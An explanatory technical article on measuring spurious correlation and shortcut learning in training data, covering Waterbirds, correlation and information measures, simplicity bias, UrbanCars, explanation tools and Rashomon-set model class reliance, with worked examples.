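# Estimating the extent of spurious correlation in training data from ensembles of predictors

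## Spurious correlation, shortcut learning, and what is being estimated

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a property of the input and the label that holds in the training data but that developers do not expect to hold in deployment. For example, cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so grass predicts the label "cow", but this prediction fails for a photograph of a cow on a beach.

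A dataset can contain many spurious correlations, and a developer may want to know how strong they are before trusting anything trained on the data. A single trained predictor (a model that maps an input to a label or a score) is poor evidence of this, because it reflects only the properties it happened to learn in training. An ensemble, a set of predictors trained for the same task and examined together, may reveal more of what predictors could have learned from the data. There is no agreed method for using an ensemble to estimate how much spurious correlation a dataset contains. The closest methods come from separate work on near-optimal models, diverse ensembles, information measures and comparisons between trained models, and they do not all measure the same thing.

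### Average loss and the Waterbirds dataset

Most classifiers come out of one recipe. A developer picks a model family, meaning all the predictors that one architecture can express, and a loss function ℓ that assigns a penalty to each wrong or unconfident prediction. Training then searches the family for the predictor f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

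This is called empirical risk minimisation. The formula has no term for which property of x the predictor uses, so the predictor can use any property that lowers the average loss.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset that most later work uses to illustrate spurious correlation. They cut birds out of photographs, labelled each one a waterbird or a landbird by its species, and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The 4,795 training images are therefore split very unevenly among the four combinations of label and background.

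| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by average loss and got 97.3% average test accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. On the group where the network did worst, accuracy was 60.0%. This second figure is the worst-group accuracy, and the average hides it easily: the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so a predictor could get every one of them wrong and barely lose a point. The corresponding training objective replaces the average over all examples with the largest of the group averages:

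minimise max over groups g of [average of ℓ(f(x), y) within g]

Waterbirds has some mislabeled species and unnatural-looking images. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the original script matches species names by substring, so it labels the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds because "Western" contains "tern". The images look unnatural because they are pasted together. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that all the multimodal language models it examined still had accuracy gaps on Waterbirds tied to the background, but cautions that the artificial look of the images may cause errors as well as the correlation. Neither problem matters much when Waterbirds serves as an illustration, because it is useful there for having a correlation whose strength is known exactly.

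### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

The bird is the core feature here and the background is the spurious one. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a formal version. Split the input into two parts, c and s. The part c is core if its distribution given the label is the same in training and in testing, and s is spurious if its distribution given the label changes:

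p_train(c | y) = p_test(c | y), while p_train(s | y) ≠ p_test(s | y)

Half of this definition concerns a distribution that the training set does not contain, so which features count as spurious depends on the intended use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the distraction. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) found that researchers rarely apply the statistical definition (a correlation without causation) and instead judge a correlation by how it affects the task.

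Spurious correlations get into datasets in two ways. Some exist in the world; for example, waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do. Others come from data collection. *Navigating Shortcuts* gives the hypothetical example of a dataset in which every waterbird photograph carries a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does.

Papers disagree on whether that second case counts as a spurious correlation. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require a spurious attribute to occur with more than one label in the training data, which rules out a signature that appears only on waterbirds. *Navigating Shortcuts* rejects this restriction, arguing that the strength of a correlation should not settle whether it is spurious. The wider definition is more useful for estimation because it includes the worst case a developer can face,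 a complete correlation, where the training data contain no example whose spurious feature points to the wrong label.

A spurious feature becomes a shortcut when a predictor relies on it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularized the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: judging by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to judge by position. Its accuracy was high on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects around.

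### Measuring how strongly a feature predicts the label

If the spurious feature is known and its value is recorded for every example, its correlation with the label can be calculated by counting examples. Three measures of this correlation are common.

The simplest measure is q, the share of conflicting examples, which are those whose spurious feature points to the wrong label. In Waterbirds these are the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land, so q is 240/4,795, or 5.0%.

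A correlation coefficient also takes account of how common each label and each feature value is. For two binary variables with counts n₁₁, n₁₀, n₀₁ and n₀₀ in the four cells, the phi coefficient is

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(r₁r₀k₁k₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the row totals and k₁ and k₀ the column totals. Papers on spurious correlation often report Cramér's V, which extends to more than two categories. For binary variables it equals φ without its sign, as *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) shows. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) puts V for Waterbirds at 0.867, and the counts in the table give the same figure.

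Mutual information measures how far knowledge of the feature reduces uncertainty about the label, in bits:

I(S;Y) = Σ p(s,y) log₂ [ p(s,y) / (p(s) p(y)) ]

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, divide the mutual information between the spurious feature S and the label Y by the average of their entropies, giving 2I(S;Y) / (H(S) + H(Y)). A value of 1 means perfect correlation. They use this measure to rank datasets by degree of spurious correlation. More elaborate information measures try to separate what the spurious feature adds from what the core feature already supplies.

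A small artificial example makes these measures easier to compare. The label y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A core feature c equals the label 95% of the time, and a spurious feature s equals it 90% of the time. Given the label, c and s are independent, so their errors are too. Because the labels are balanced and errors are equally likely in both directions, the formulas simplify to φ = 1 − 2q and I = 1 − H(q), where q is the probability that the feature differs from the label and H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The correlation of s with the label is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8.

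| Measure | c in the example | s in the example | Background in Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share pointing to the wrong label | 5% | 10% | 5.0% |
| Correlation φ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Largest P(feature given label) / P(feature) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

The last row is the "bias level" used in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The measures agree on the order of c and s but disagree on where the Waterbirds background ranks. By share of conflicting examples, the background is as good a predictor as c. By raw mutual information it is hardly better than s, and by bias level it is far ahead of both. The measures disagree because fewer than a quarter of the Waterbirds images show waterbirds, which leaves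 less uncertainty about the label to remove and makes a water background rare enough to stand out when it occurs. An estimate of "the degree of spurious correlation" therefore means little until its author names the measure, and comparisons between datasets with different label balances need particular care.

### The data, the predictor and the lost accuracy

Every number in that table describes a dataset. Training a predictor on the data introduces two more quantities, and writers on the subject often treat all three as the same.

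One quantity is reliance, or how much a predictor's performance depends on the feature. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, screens for reliance using training examples where a cue is present but the true label contradicts it. If the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent, the method counts this as a sign of reliance. The other quantity is the accuracy lost when the correlation breaks. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) measure this loss as the relative drop in test accuracy from data where the correlation holds to data where they have removed it by intervention.

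In the two-feature example, two predictors can fit the same data, with the same correlation of 0.8, and lose very different amounts of accuracy when s changes. A predictor that outputs c is right 95% of the time in every group, regardless of s, so it loses none. A predictor that outputs s is right 90% of the time in training but never right on conflicting examples. If s becomes a coin flip, this predictor's accuracy falls to 50%, a loss of 40 percentage points.

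A third predictor combines both features by Bayes' rule. When c and s agree, the odds on their shared answer are 19 × 9, or 171 to 1. When they disagree, the odds favour c by 19 to 9. The predictor therefore always chooses the same label as the first one, and it keeps its 95% accuracy when s stops predicting the label. Its average log loss (the usual training loss for classifiers, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label) is 0.17 bits in training, against 0.29 for the best predictor that uses c alone, so it minimises the training objective. If s becomes a coin flip, the loss rises to 0.50 bits. This rise shows that the predictor's confidence relies on s, which a test that measures only accuracy would miss.

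Experiments on real networks show the same separation. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that digit and colour nearly always went together. Networks trained to name the digit lost 47.79% of their accuracy on images where the pairing no longer held, relative to networks trained on unbiased data. When colour was the label and the digit was the spurious feature, the loss was 0.03%. Correlation is symmetric, so it was equally strong in both cases, and the difference in loss came from which feature was easier to learn.

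Training choices matter as well. Sagawa and colleagues held Waterbirds and the architecture fixed and changed only how they trained. Worst-group accuracy was 60.0% under standard settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and a correspondingly lower learning rate, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in all three cases. Yang and colleagues, after tuning the settings, got a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% from average-loss training on the same dataset, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three random seeds. An estimate of the extent of spurious correlation based on a single network would therefore vary widely depending on which of these networks was used.

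A weaker correlation does not guarantee a smaller loss of accuracy either. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the usual task is to predict blond or dark hair, with gender as the spurious feature. *Selective Augmentation* reports a Cramér's V of 0.307 for CelebA, little more than a third of the Waterbirds value. Yet worst-group accuracy in Sagawa and colleagues' standard runs was lower on CelebA than on Waterbirds, at 41.1%. Dharmasiri and colleagues similarly found that training on a subset of data selected for a lower bias level did not reliably make the classifier more robust.

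Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, abandon mutual information because of such mismatches. They argue that it measures how often feature and label occur together but not how easily a model can learn either one. For example, a model that receives only greyscale input cannot exploit a colour correlation, however strong. Their replacement, K, uses two predictors, one trained normally and one trained with extra weight on examples from small groups. K is the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihoods that the reweighted and the normal predictor assign to the worst test group. It is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, which reverses the order given by Cramér's V. K is the better tool for their purpose, which is to help practitioners find the benchmark that most resembles their own problem. But it depends on the architecture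 and training method as well as the dataset, and it needs group labels, so it cannot replace a measure of the data alone.

### Routes from an ensemble to an estimate

The goal is to estimate the strength of the spurious correlation in the data in the harder case where nobody has listed the spurious features beforehand or recorded their values. Several lines of work approach this using sets of predictors.

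- Work on the near-optimal set, or Rashomon set, considers every predictor in a family whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best; *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines how far such predictors rely on different features, and *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) credits Fisher, Rudin and Dominici with a measure of that variation, model class reliance.
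- Researchers also train several predictors in the same way, apart from the random seed, and look at the inputs on which they disagree.
- Diverse-ensemble methods change the training objective to push the predictors apart, so that different members use different features.
- Restricted predictors see only the suspect part of the input, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), where a classifier that read only one sentence of each pair still reached 61.6% on a task about how the two sentences relate, against 33.3% for guessing.
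- Information measures such as the one in *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets* (2024) aim to score the dataset itself, by how far it steers predictors towards the spurious features over the core ones.
- Comparisons across separately trained models work backwards from models to data: *idSCD* (2026) tabulates how strongly each keyword goes with each label in a trained text model and uses the pattern to infer whether a given dataset was in its training mixture.

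## Why one predictor gives a poor estimate

A developer can test how much a predictor relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the examples and measuring how far accuracy falls. In the two-feature example, shuffling the spurious feature s has no effect on the predictor that outputs the core feature c. Its measured reliance on s is therefore zero, despite the correlation of 0.8 between s and the label. For the predictor that outputs s, shuffling c has no effect, so the better feature looks useless. Both predictors fit the same data, and a developer who trains once sees only one of them.

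Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved a similar result for linear regression in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. In their setting, the label depends only on the core part of the input and noise, but the spurious part correlates with the core part and therefore with the label. To test a trained model, they keep the spurious part of an example, replace its core part with one from an unrelated example, and compute C, the covariance between the model's output and the original label. A model that ignores the spurious part has C = 0.

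For ordinary least squares, the expected value of C is zero however strongly the two parts correlate, because the method recovers the true coefficients on average, and these are zero for the spurious part. Label noise adds an error, but it averages out. But most developers add a penalty λ on large coefficients, and C then rises with λ until a very heavy penalty shrinks every output towards zero. Under the paper's conditions, C is still rising at the λ with the lowest test loss, so tuning for accuracy produces a model that relies on the spurious part. Wide nonlinear models can rely on it even with λ = 0, because they behave like linear regression with a built-in penalty whose size depends on the activation function (the nonlinear step inside the network). In simulations with λ = 0, C was positive with one common activation function and about zero with a nearly linear one.

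### Simplicity bias, predictivity and availability

Neural networks tend to rely on simple features and leave complex ones unused, even when the complex ones predict better. This tendency is called simplicity bias. Researchers have defined "simple" in several ways, including the size of the smallest network that can learn the feature and the number of straight segments needed to separate the classes.

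Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, replaced this loose idea with two quantities that an experimenter can vary separately. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They built artificial datasets from a core value z_c and a shortcut value z_s, each drawn from a bell curve centred at +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The predictivity ρ of a feature is the probability that its sign gives the right label, and it fixes μ:

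ρ = P(y = sign(z)), μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1)

where erf is the error function. The network never receives z_c and z_s directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions and the multipliers α_s and α_c set the availability of each feature. A larger multiplier is like giving a feature more pixels or higher contrast.

Hermann and colleagues then ran each trained network on a grid of 900 points covering the combinations of z_s and z_c. To score a network, they measured how closely its predictions followed the sign of z_s and subtracted how closely they followed the sign of z_c. Even the best possible classifier can make some use of the shortcut, because z_s and z_c are correlated, so the researchers subtracted that classifier's score from the network's and called the difference the shortcut bias.

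When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more available one. They could still prefer the shortcut when it was less predictive but much more available. Bias was clear in one setting where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and a multiplier 64 times that of the core feature, and deeper networks were more biased there. In a separate comparison, networks with nonlinear activations were more biased than linear ones.

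The paper also contains a theorem about very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product α × μ, whereas α makes no difference in a linear network. If the features in the two-feature example kept their predictivities but followed bell curves, μ would be 1.64 for c and 1.28 for s, and the network would become more sensitive to s once α for s exceeded about 1.28 times α for c. The theorem relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, not its size in a real network.

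Similar effects appear in images. When the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, a ResNet-18 (a small standard image network) favoured the colour of the larger shape even when it was the poorer predictor. As the researchers made the background more predictive in images sampled from Waterbirds, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. It recovered when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour. Converting a measurement of reliance into a correlation therefore requires knowing how available the feature is.

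For *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Delzer and Bender prepared four small datasets in which the spurious feature agreed with the label in exactly 98% of examples, a correlation of 0.96. They trained one ResNet-18 from random weights on each.

| Task | Spurious feature | Average accuracy over the four groups | Worst-group accuracy |
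|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not (CelebA) | Opacity of an added watermark | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Cancer in tissue slides (Camelyon17) | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond or not (CelebA) | Gender | 72.7% | 38.2% |

A predictor that used only the spurious feature would score 50% and 0%. The network trained on squares came close to this. It made almost no use of the small square's brightness, even though that brightness always defines the label. The network trained on hair colour relied much less on its spurious feature. Delzer and Bender attribute the difference to gender being harder to recognise than a bright background, but the core features also vary in difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate that cause. Still, it shows that four datasets with the same degree of spurious correlation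 can look very different when each is judged by a single predictor.

### Features that a network learns late

If networks learn available features first, a developer might try to find the spurious ones by watching the order of learning. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied how far this works. Their tool is the neural tangent kernel, a function K that gives, for any two inputs, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. The kernel splits the training task into independent directions, called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the remaining error in direction i after time t shrinks in proportion to

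exp(−η λᵢ t)

where η is the learning rate. Directions with large eigenvalues are therefore learned first.

For a linear network and data that fall into clusters, Lim and colleagues proved that directions towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues if the clusters lie at similar distances from the origin. In a dataset like Waterbirds, the large clusters are the birds on their usual backgrounds, so the network learns the shortcut quickly. Directions towards larger clusters also keep more influence on the output after training, but only if examples vary within each cluster. When that variation is close to zero, cluster size no longer affects this influence. This is a criticism of the theorem by Hermann and colleagues, which assumes the variation is small.

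They then defined a measure of availability for real datasets. For a candidate labelling g of the training examples,

A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

which is high when g lines up with the directions that the network learns fastest. On handwritten digits with a small patch as the shortcut, availability increased with the size of the patch. It also increased with the correlation between the shortcut and the label. The measure therefore combines the two quantities that Hermann and colleagues had separated, and a developer cannot use it to remove the effect of availability and leave a clean estimate of predictivity.

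The evidence from photographs is weaker. The researchers looked at which groups a trained network misclassified and wrote down the rule the network seemed to follow. For Waterbirds, the rule was to label an image "waterbird" only if it shows a waterbird on water. This rule differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land, which are about 1% of the training images. The rule's availability was higher than the true label's by 0.015 on average over five runs, with a spread of 0.045.

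Availability can also miss a shortcut completely. Lim and colleagues made the birds 40% smaller in Waterbirds, a dataset designed with the background as a shortcut, and trained a ResNet-18 on it from random weights. The network first labelled every image a landbird, which is right for more than three quarters of the training set, and only later learned to use the background. By the end, its test predictions agreed with the background more often than with the species, but the background's availability had stayed below that of the true label throughout. The researchers concluded that the measure cannot detect a shortcut that a network learns later than another one.

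The starting weights also affect which features a predictor relies on. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights on photographs of cats and dogs, in which the animal's colour predicted the label, classified by colour. The same architecture, trained on the same photographs after pretraining on the large ImageNet collection, which already contains cats and dogs, relied more on the animal itself.

### How one shortcut hides another

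Most of these experiments have a single planted shortcut. Real datasets often contain several, and a predictor's use of one affects how much it uses the others.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (for example, an alley or a forest road) and the extra object (for example, a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the label in 95% of training images. The two cues are independent given the label, so both match it in 90.25% of training images and neither does in only 0.25%.

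A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way got 97.6% accuracy on test data weighted like the training set. Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when only the background was misleading, and 11.2 points lower when only the object was. When both were misleading, it was 69.2 points lower, far more than the sum of the separate losses. If one cue still points to the right answer, it offsets much of the accuracy lost to the other, so a test that alters one suspected feature at a time can badly understate how much the model relies on these cues. A developer would have to know about both cues to find the larger drop.

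Li and colleagues then tried to suppress one shortcut with training methods that used labels for it. One method minimised the loss on the worst group, as described for Waterbirds. Another discarded examples until the groups were equal in size.

| Training method | Shortcut labels given | Loss when background misleads | Loss when object misleads | Loss when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
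| Worst-group objective | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Worst-group objective | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Equal group sizes | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Equal group sizes | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Worst-group objective | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain. Suppressing the object shortcut doubled the loss from a misleading background under one method and roughly quadrupled it under the other, although the background was equally predictive in the original data in every case. This is probably because the background is the easiest remaining way to reduce the training loss once the object is no longer useful. The standard network had been using only part of the background's predictive information.

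The estimate also depends on when training stops. After one pass through the data, the standard network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, the two figures were about equal. A developer who examined the network after the first pass would have identified the background as the main problem and underestimated the object's influence.

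The researchers also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many photographs of cartons in ImageNet's training set have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of those in its validation set do. To test whether models relied on the watermark, the researchers added a similar one to every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across a wide range of models. Results on the ordinary validation set had shown little sign of the shortcut beyond a low accuracy of 48% on cartons.

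Suppressing one shortcut had much less effect on the others in ImageNet than in UrbanCars. After training on images with altered textures, adding a watermark raised accuracy on the carton class by 36 points instead of 30, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. The accuracy drop from misleading backgrounds grew from 5.19 to 5.66 points. Most other increases for ResNet-50 were similar in size. The strong trade-off therefore comes from a dataset with two planted cues of equal strength, and it may often be weak in natural data.

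Adding a shortcut to the training data can also make a predictor look more robust. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a nine-class version of ImageNet and found that the models relied heavily on backgrounds and only slightly on added watermarks. When the training data contained both cues, performance on altered test images fell between the results for each cue alone. The model trained on both was therefore more robust than the one trained with backgrounds only, even though its training data contained more spurious features.

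### Explanation tools applied to one predictor

In the examples so far, the experimenters mostly knew which features to test. When they don't, a common approach is to train one predictor and use an explanation tool to see which features it relies on. Many of these tools produce heatmaps. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, starts from the network's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until every pixel has a share. Heatmaps can expose a shortcut clearly. ResNet-50's heatmaps for ImageNet photographs of cartons, for instance, highlight the watermark.

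A clean heatmap is much weaker evidence. Delzer and Bender point out that some images do not contain the spurious feature, so their heatmaps look sensible even when the network relies on that feature in other images. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) is meant to solve this by computing heatmaps for a whole dataset and grouping similar ones. Each group may then correspond to a different strategy, such as relying on the mouth or the watermark.

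SpRAy was tested on nine versions of five datasets to see whether its groups matched the known values of the spurious feature. It worked well on the squares, where the feature was simply a bright or dark background. It gave usable labels for five of the nine versions, and some of those labels were poor. In one version of the smiling task, SpRAy placed 30 unsmiling faces in the group with an opaque watermark, and only 20% of them belonged there. It found no reliable groups for gender in the hair-colour task. These were hard conditions, as the smallest groups often had just ten images.

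The test was also too easy because the researchers knew what they were looking for, tried many settings, and drew most of the groups by hand after inspecting plots. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable labels. They doubt that someone who did not already know the spurious feature could get the same results.

SpRAy also found features that the experimenters had not been looking for. In the tissue slides it grouped images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and in the hair-colour task it often grouped faces by background colour. Both may actually be spurious correlations in those small samples, but the datasets had no labels for these features, so this could not be checked. SpRAy is therefore useful for suggesting possible spurious correlations, even where it fails to measure the one that the experimenter planted.

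A concept activation vector measures how sensitive a network is to a chosen concept, using the direction in its internal activations that separates examples with the concept from examples without it. Someone has to supply those examples, so the method can only test concepts they already suspect. Counterfactual explainers don't need such examples. They change an image as little as possible until the predicted label flips, and a person then looks at what changed. In one example from the smiling task, the explainer made the watermark more opaque and left the mouth unchanged, which suggested that the network was using the watermark.

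Better tools would not remove the main limitation. Even a perfect explanation of the predictor that outputs c would correctly show that the predictor does not use s.

### What a diagnosis of one predictor does establish

A positive result can set a lower limit on the spurious correlation in the data. Suppose a tester replaces each example's core feature with an unrelated one, as Bombari and Mondelli do, and leaves s in place. Any connection between the predictor's output and the original label must then come through s. The output therefore cannot carry more information about the label than s does, which is 0.53 bits in the two-feature example.

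The predictor that outputs s reaches this limit, and the one that outputs c gives zero. The predictor that combines both features by Bayes' rule gives zero if the tester looks only at its labels, because they always follow c. But its probabilities take four values, one for each combination of c and s, so they determine s and give the full 0.53 bits. A tester should therefore record probabilities as well as labels. Even then, a tester who doesn't already know the answer can't tell whether a predictor has reached the limit or fallen far short of it, so a result of zero doesn't rule out a spurious correlation.

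Bombari and Mondelli report a matching result for regression with a penalty. In large samples, their measure C cannot exceed the largest singular value of the covariance matrix between the spurious and core parts, which measures how strongly the two parts vary together. C in a trained model can be anywhere between zero and that limit, depending on the penalty.

This lower limit holds only if the tester can separate s from the rest of the input and runs the test on examples from the dataset in question. Reliance found in other ways may have come from different data. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that adding the watermark raised CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. They traced this to a probable source in web-scale training data, where many carton photographs have watermarks.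 The result reveals a spurious correlation in CLIP's training data, but it would have been the same if none of the cartons in ImageNet had watermarks.

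## The set of near-optimal predictors and its range of reliance

In the two-feature example, a developer who could look at every good predictor instead of only one would see both the rule that outputs c and the rule that outputs s. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) turned this idea into a measurement.

The analyst first chooses a family F, a loss L and a tolerance ε. The near-optimal set, or Rashomon set, then contains every predictor in the family whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference predictor:

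R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }

The name "Rashomon set" comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. The natural reference is the best predictor in the family, but with a finite sample nobody knows which one that is. Fisher and colleagues therefore let the analyst fix a reference in advance, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses to predict injury severity. A reference worse than the best predictor only makes the set larger.

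To measure reliance on a feature, they divide the average loss after shuffling it (e_switch) by the average loss on the original examples (e_orig):

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

A reliance of 1 means that shuffling the feature makes no difference, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance in the near-optimal set:

MCR(ε) = [ min MR(f), max MR(f) ] over all f in R(ε)

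If the lower end is high, every good predictor in the family relies heavily on the feature. If the upper end is close to 1, no good predictor relies on it much, and a developer can drop it with little loss of accuracy. The main advantage of the range over a test of one predictor is that it does not depend on the random seed, the learning rate or other training choices.

### The range for every rule of two features

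Only 16 rules turn a pair of binary values (c, s) into a binary label, so we can check them all. Four have an error of 10% or less, and the next best has an error of 47.5%.

The rule "c and s" outputs 1 only if both features are 1. When the label is 1, the rule is right if both features are right, which happens in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases, so it errs in 14.5%. When the label is 0, it errs only if both features are wrong, in 0.5% of cases. The average error is 7.5%. Shuffling turns s into a coin flip, which raises the two error rates to 52.5% and 2.5% and their average to 27.5%. The rule's reliance on s is therefore 27.5/7.5, or about 3.7.

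| Rule | Error | Error after shuffling s | Reliance on s | Reliance on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 5% | 5% | 1 | 10 |
| c and s | 7.5% | 27.5% | 3.7 | 4 |
| c or s | 7.5% | 27.5% | 3.7 | 4 |
| s | 10% | 50% | 5 | 1 |

With the best rule as the reference, the range depends on how much extra error the analyst tolerates.

| Tolerance | Rules in the set | Range for s | Range for c |
|---|---|---|---|
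| 0.01 | c | [1, 1] | [10, 10] |
| 0.03 | c, "c and s", "c or s" | [1, 3.7] | [4, 10] |
| 0.05 | All four | [1, 5] | [1, 10] |

At a tolerance of 0.01, s looks useless despite its correlation of 0.8 with the label. At 0.05, the upper end is high enough to recover that correlation. A rule that outputs s has error q before shuffling and 50% afterwards, so its reliance is 0.5/q, and the formula φ = 1 − 2q becomes

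φ = 1 − 1/MR

A reliance of 5 gives φ = 0.8. This works only if the tolerance is at least the gap in error between the best rule and a rule that uses s alone. A developer who hasn't identified s cannot know that gap. At a tolerance of 0.03, the same formula would give φ = 0.73.

The ranges also do not show which feature is spurious, because model class reliance measures only how much a predictor can rely on a feature and still have a low loss. At 0.05 both ranges start at 1, and the range for c goes higher only because c is the better predictor. If c were the background of a photograph and s were the animal, every number in the tables would be the same.

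### How the family and the loss change the range

Suppose the family cannot compute c, perhaps because the network is too small. The only rules left are s, its opposite and the two constant answers. The range for s is then [5, 5] at any tolerance below 0.4, so s looks indispensable even though the data have not changed.

Enlarging the family can also widen the range. If the family also includes rules that choose at random between the existing ones, then a rule that outputs s for a fifth of its predictions and c for the rest has an error of 6%. This rule qualifies as near-optimal at a tolerance of 0.01, and it raises the upper end of the range for s from 1 to 2.3.

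The choice of loss can change the conclusion. With log loss, the best predictor combines both features by Bayes' rule. Shuffling s raises its loss from 0.17 to 0.50 bits, so its reliance on s is 2.9. At zero tolerance, the range for s is therefore [2.9, 2.9], compared with [1, 1] when the loss was error rate. A predictor that ignores s has a log loss of at least 0.29 bits, so the lower end of the range stays above 1 until the tolerance reaches about 0.12 bits.

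Another problem with shuffling correlated features is that it creates combinations that rarely or never occur in the data. Fisher and colleagues propose a conditional version that shuffles a feature only among examples with the same values for all the other features. Shuffling s only among examples with the same c raises the error of the rule that outputs s from 10% to 17.6%. The rule's conditional reliance on s is therefore 1.8 instead of 5, because the shuffled s keeps the information it shares with c. Conditional reliance measures only what s adds to c. But it requires examples that match on all the other features, which are easy to find when there is one binary feature to match and very hard to find with photographs.

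Another common test is to remove the feature, retrain and compare the losses. In the example, the best rule without s still has an error of 5%, so this test would give s no importance. It measures whether the family needs the feature, which is closer to the lower end of the range.

### Computing the range without listing every predictor

Listing every predictor soon becomes impossible. There are more than 9.338 × 10²⁰ decision trees of depth 4 on ten binary features, according to *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024).

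Fisher and colleagues avoid the list by bounding the two ends of the range. For the upper end, they choose a negative number γ and find the lowest value h that any predictor in the family gives to

e_orig(f) + γ e_switch(f)

Every predictor's value is then at least h. Dividing by e_orig gives 1 + γ MR(f) ≥ h / e_orig(f). If h is not negative and no predictor in the near-optimal set has a loss above ε_abs, it follows that

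MR(f) ≤ (h / ε_abs − 1) / γ

This holds for every predictor in the set, and a binary search finds the γ that gives the tightest bound. In the example with a tolerance of 0.03, ε_abs is 0.08. Setting γ to −0.10 gives an upper bound of 4.4, −0.12 gives 4.2, and the best choice, −1/9, gives 4.0. The true maximum is 3.7. The bound is slightly loose because it also covers random mixtures of the rules, whose maximum is exactly 4.0.

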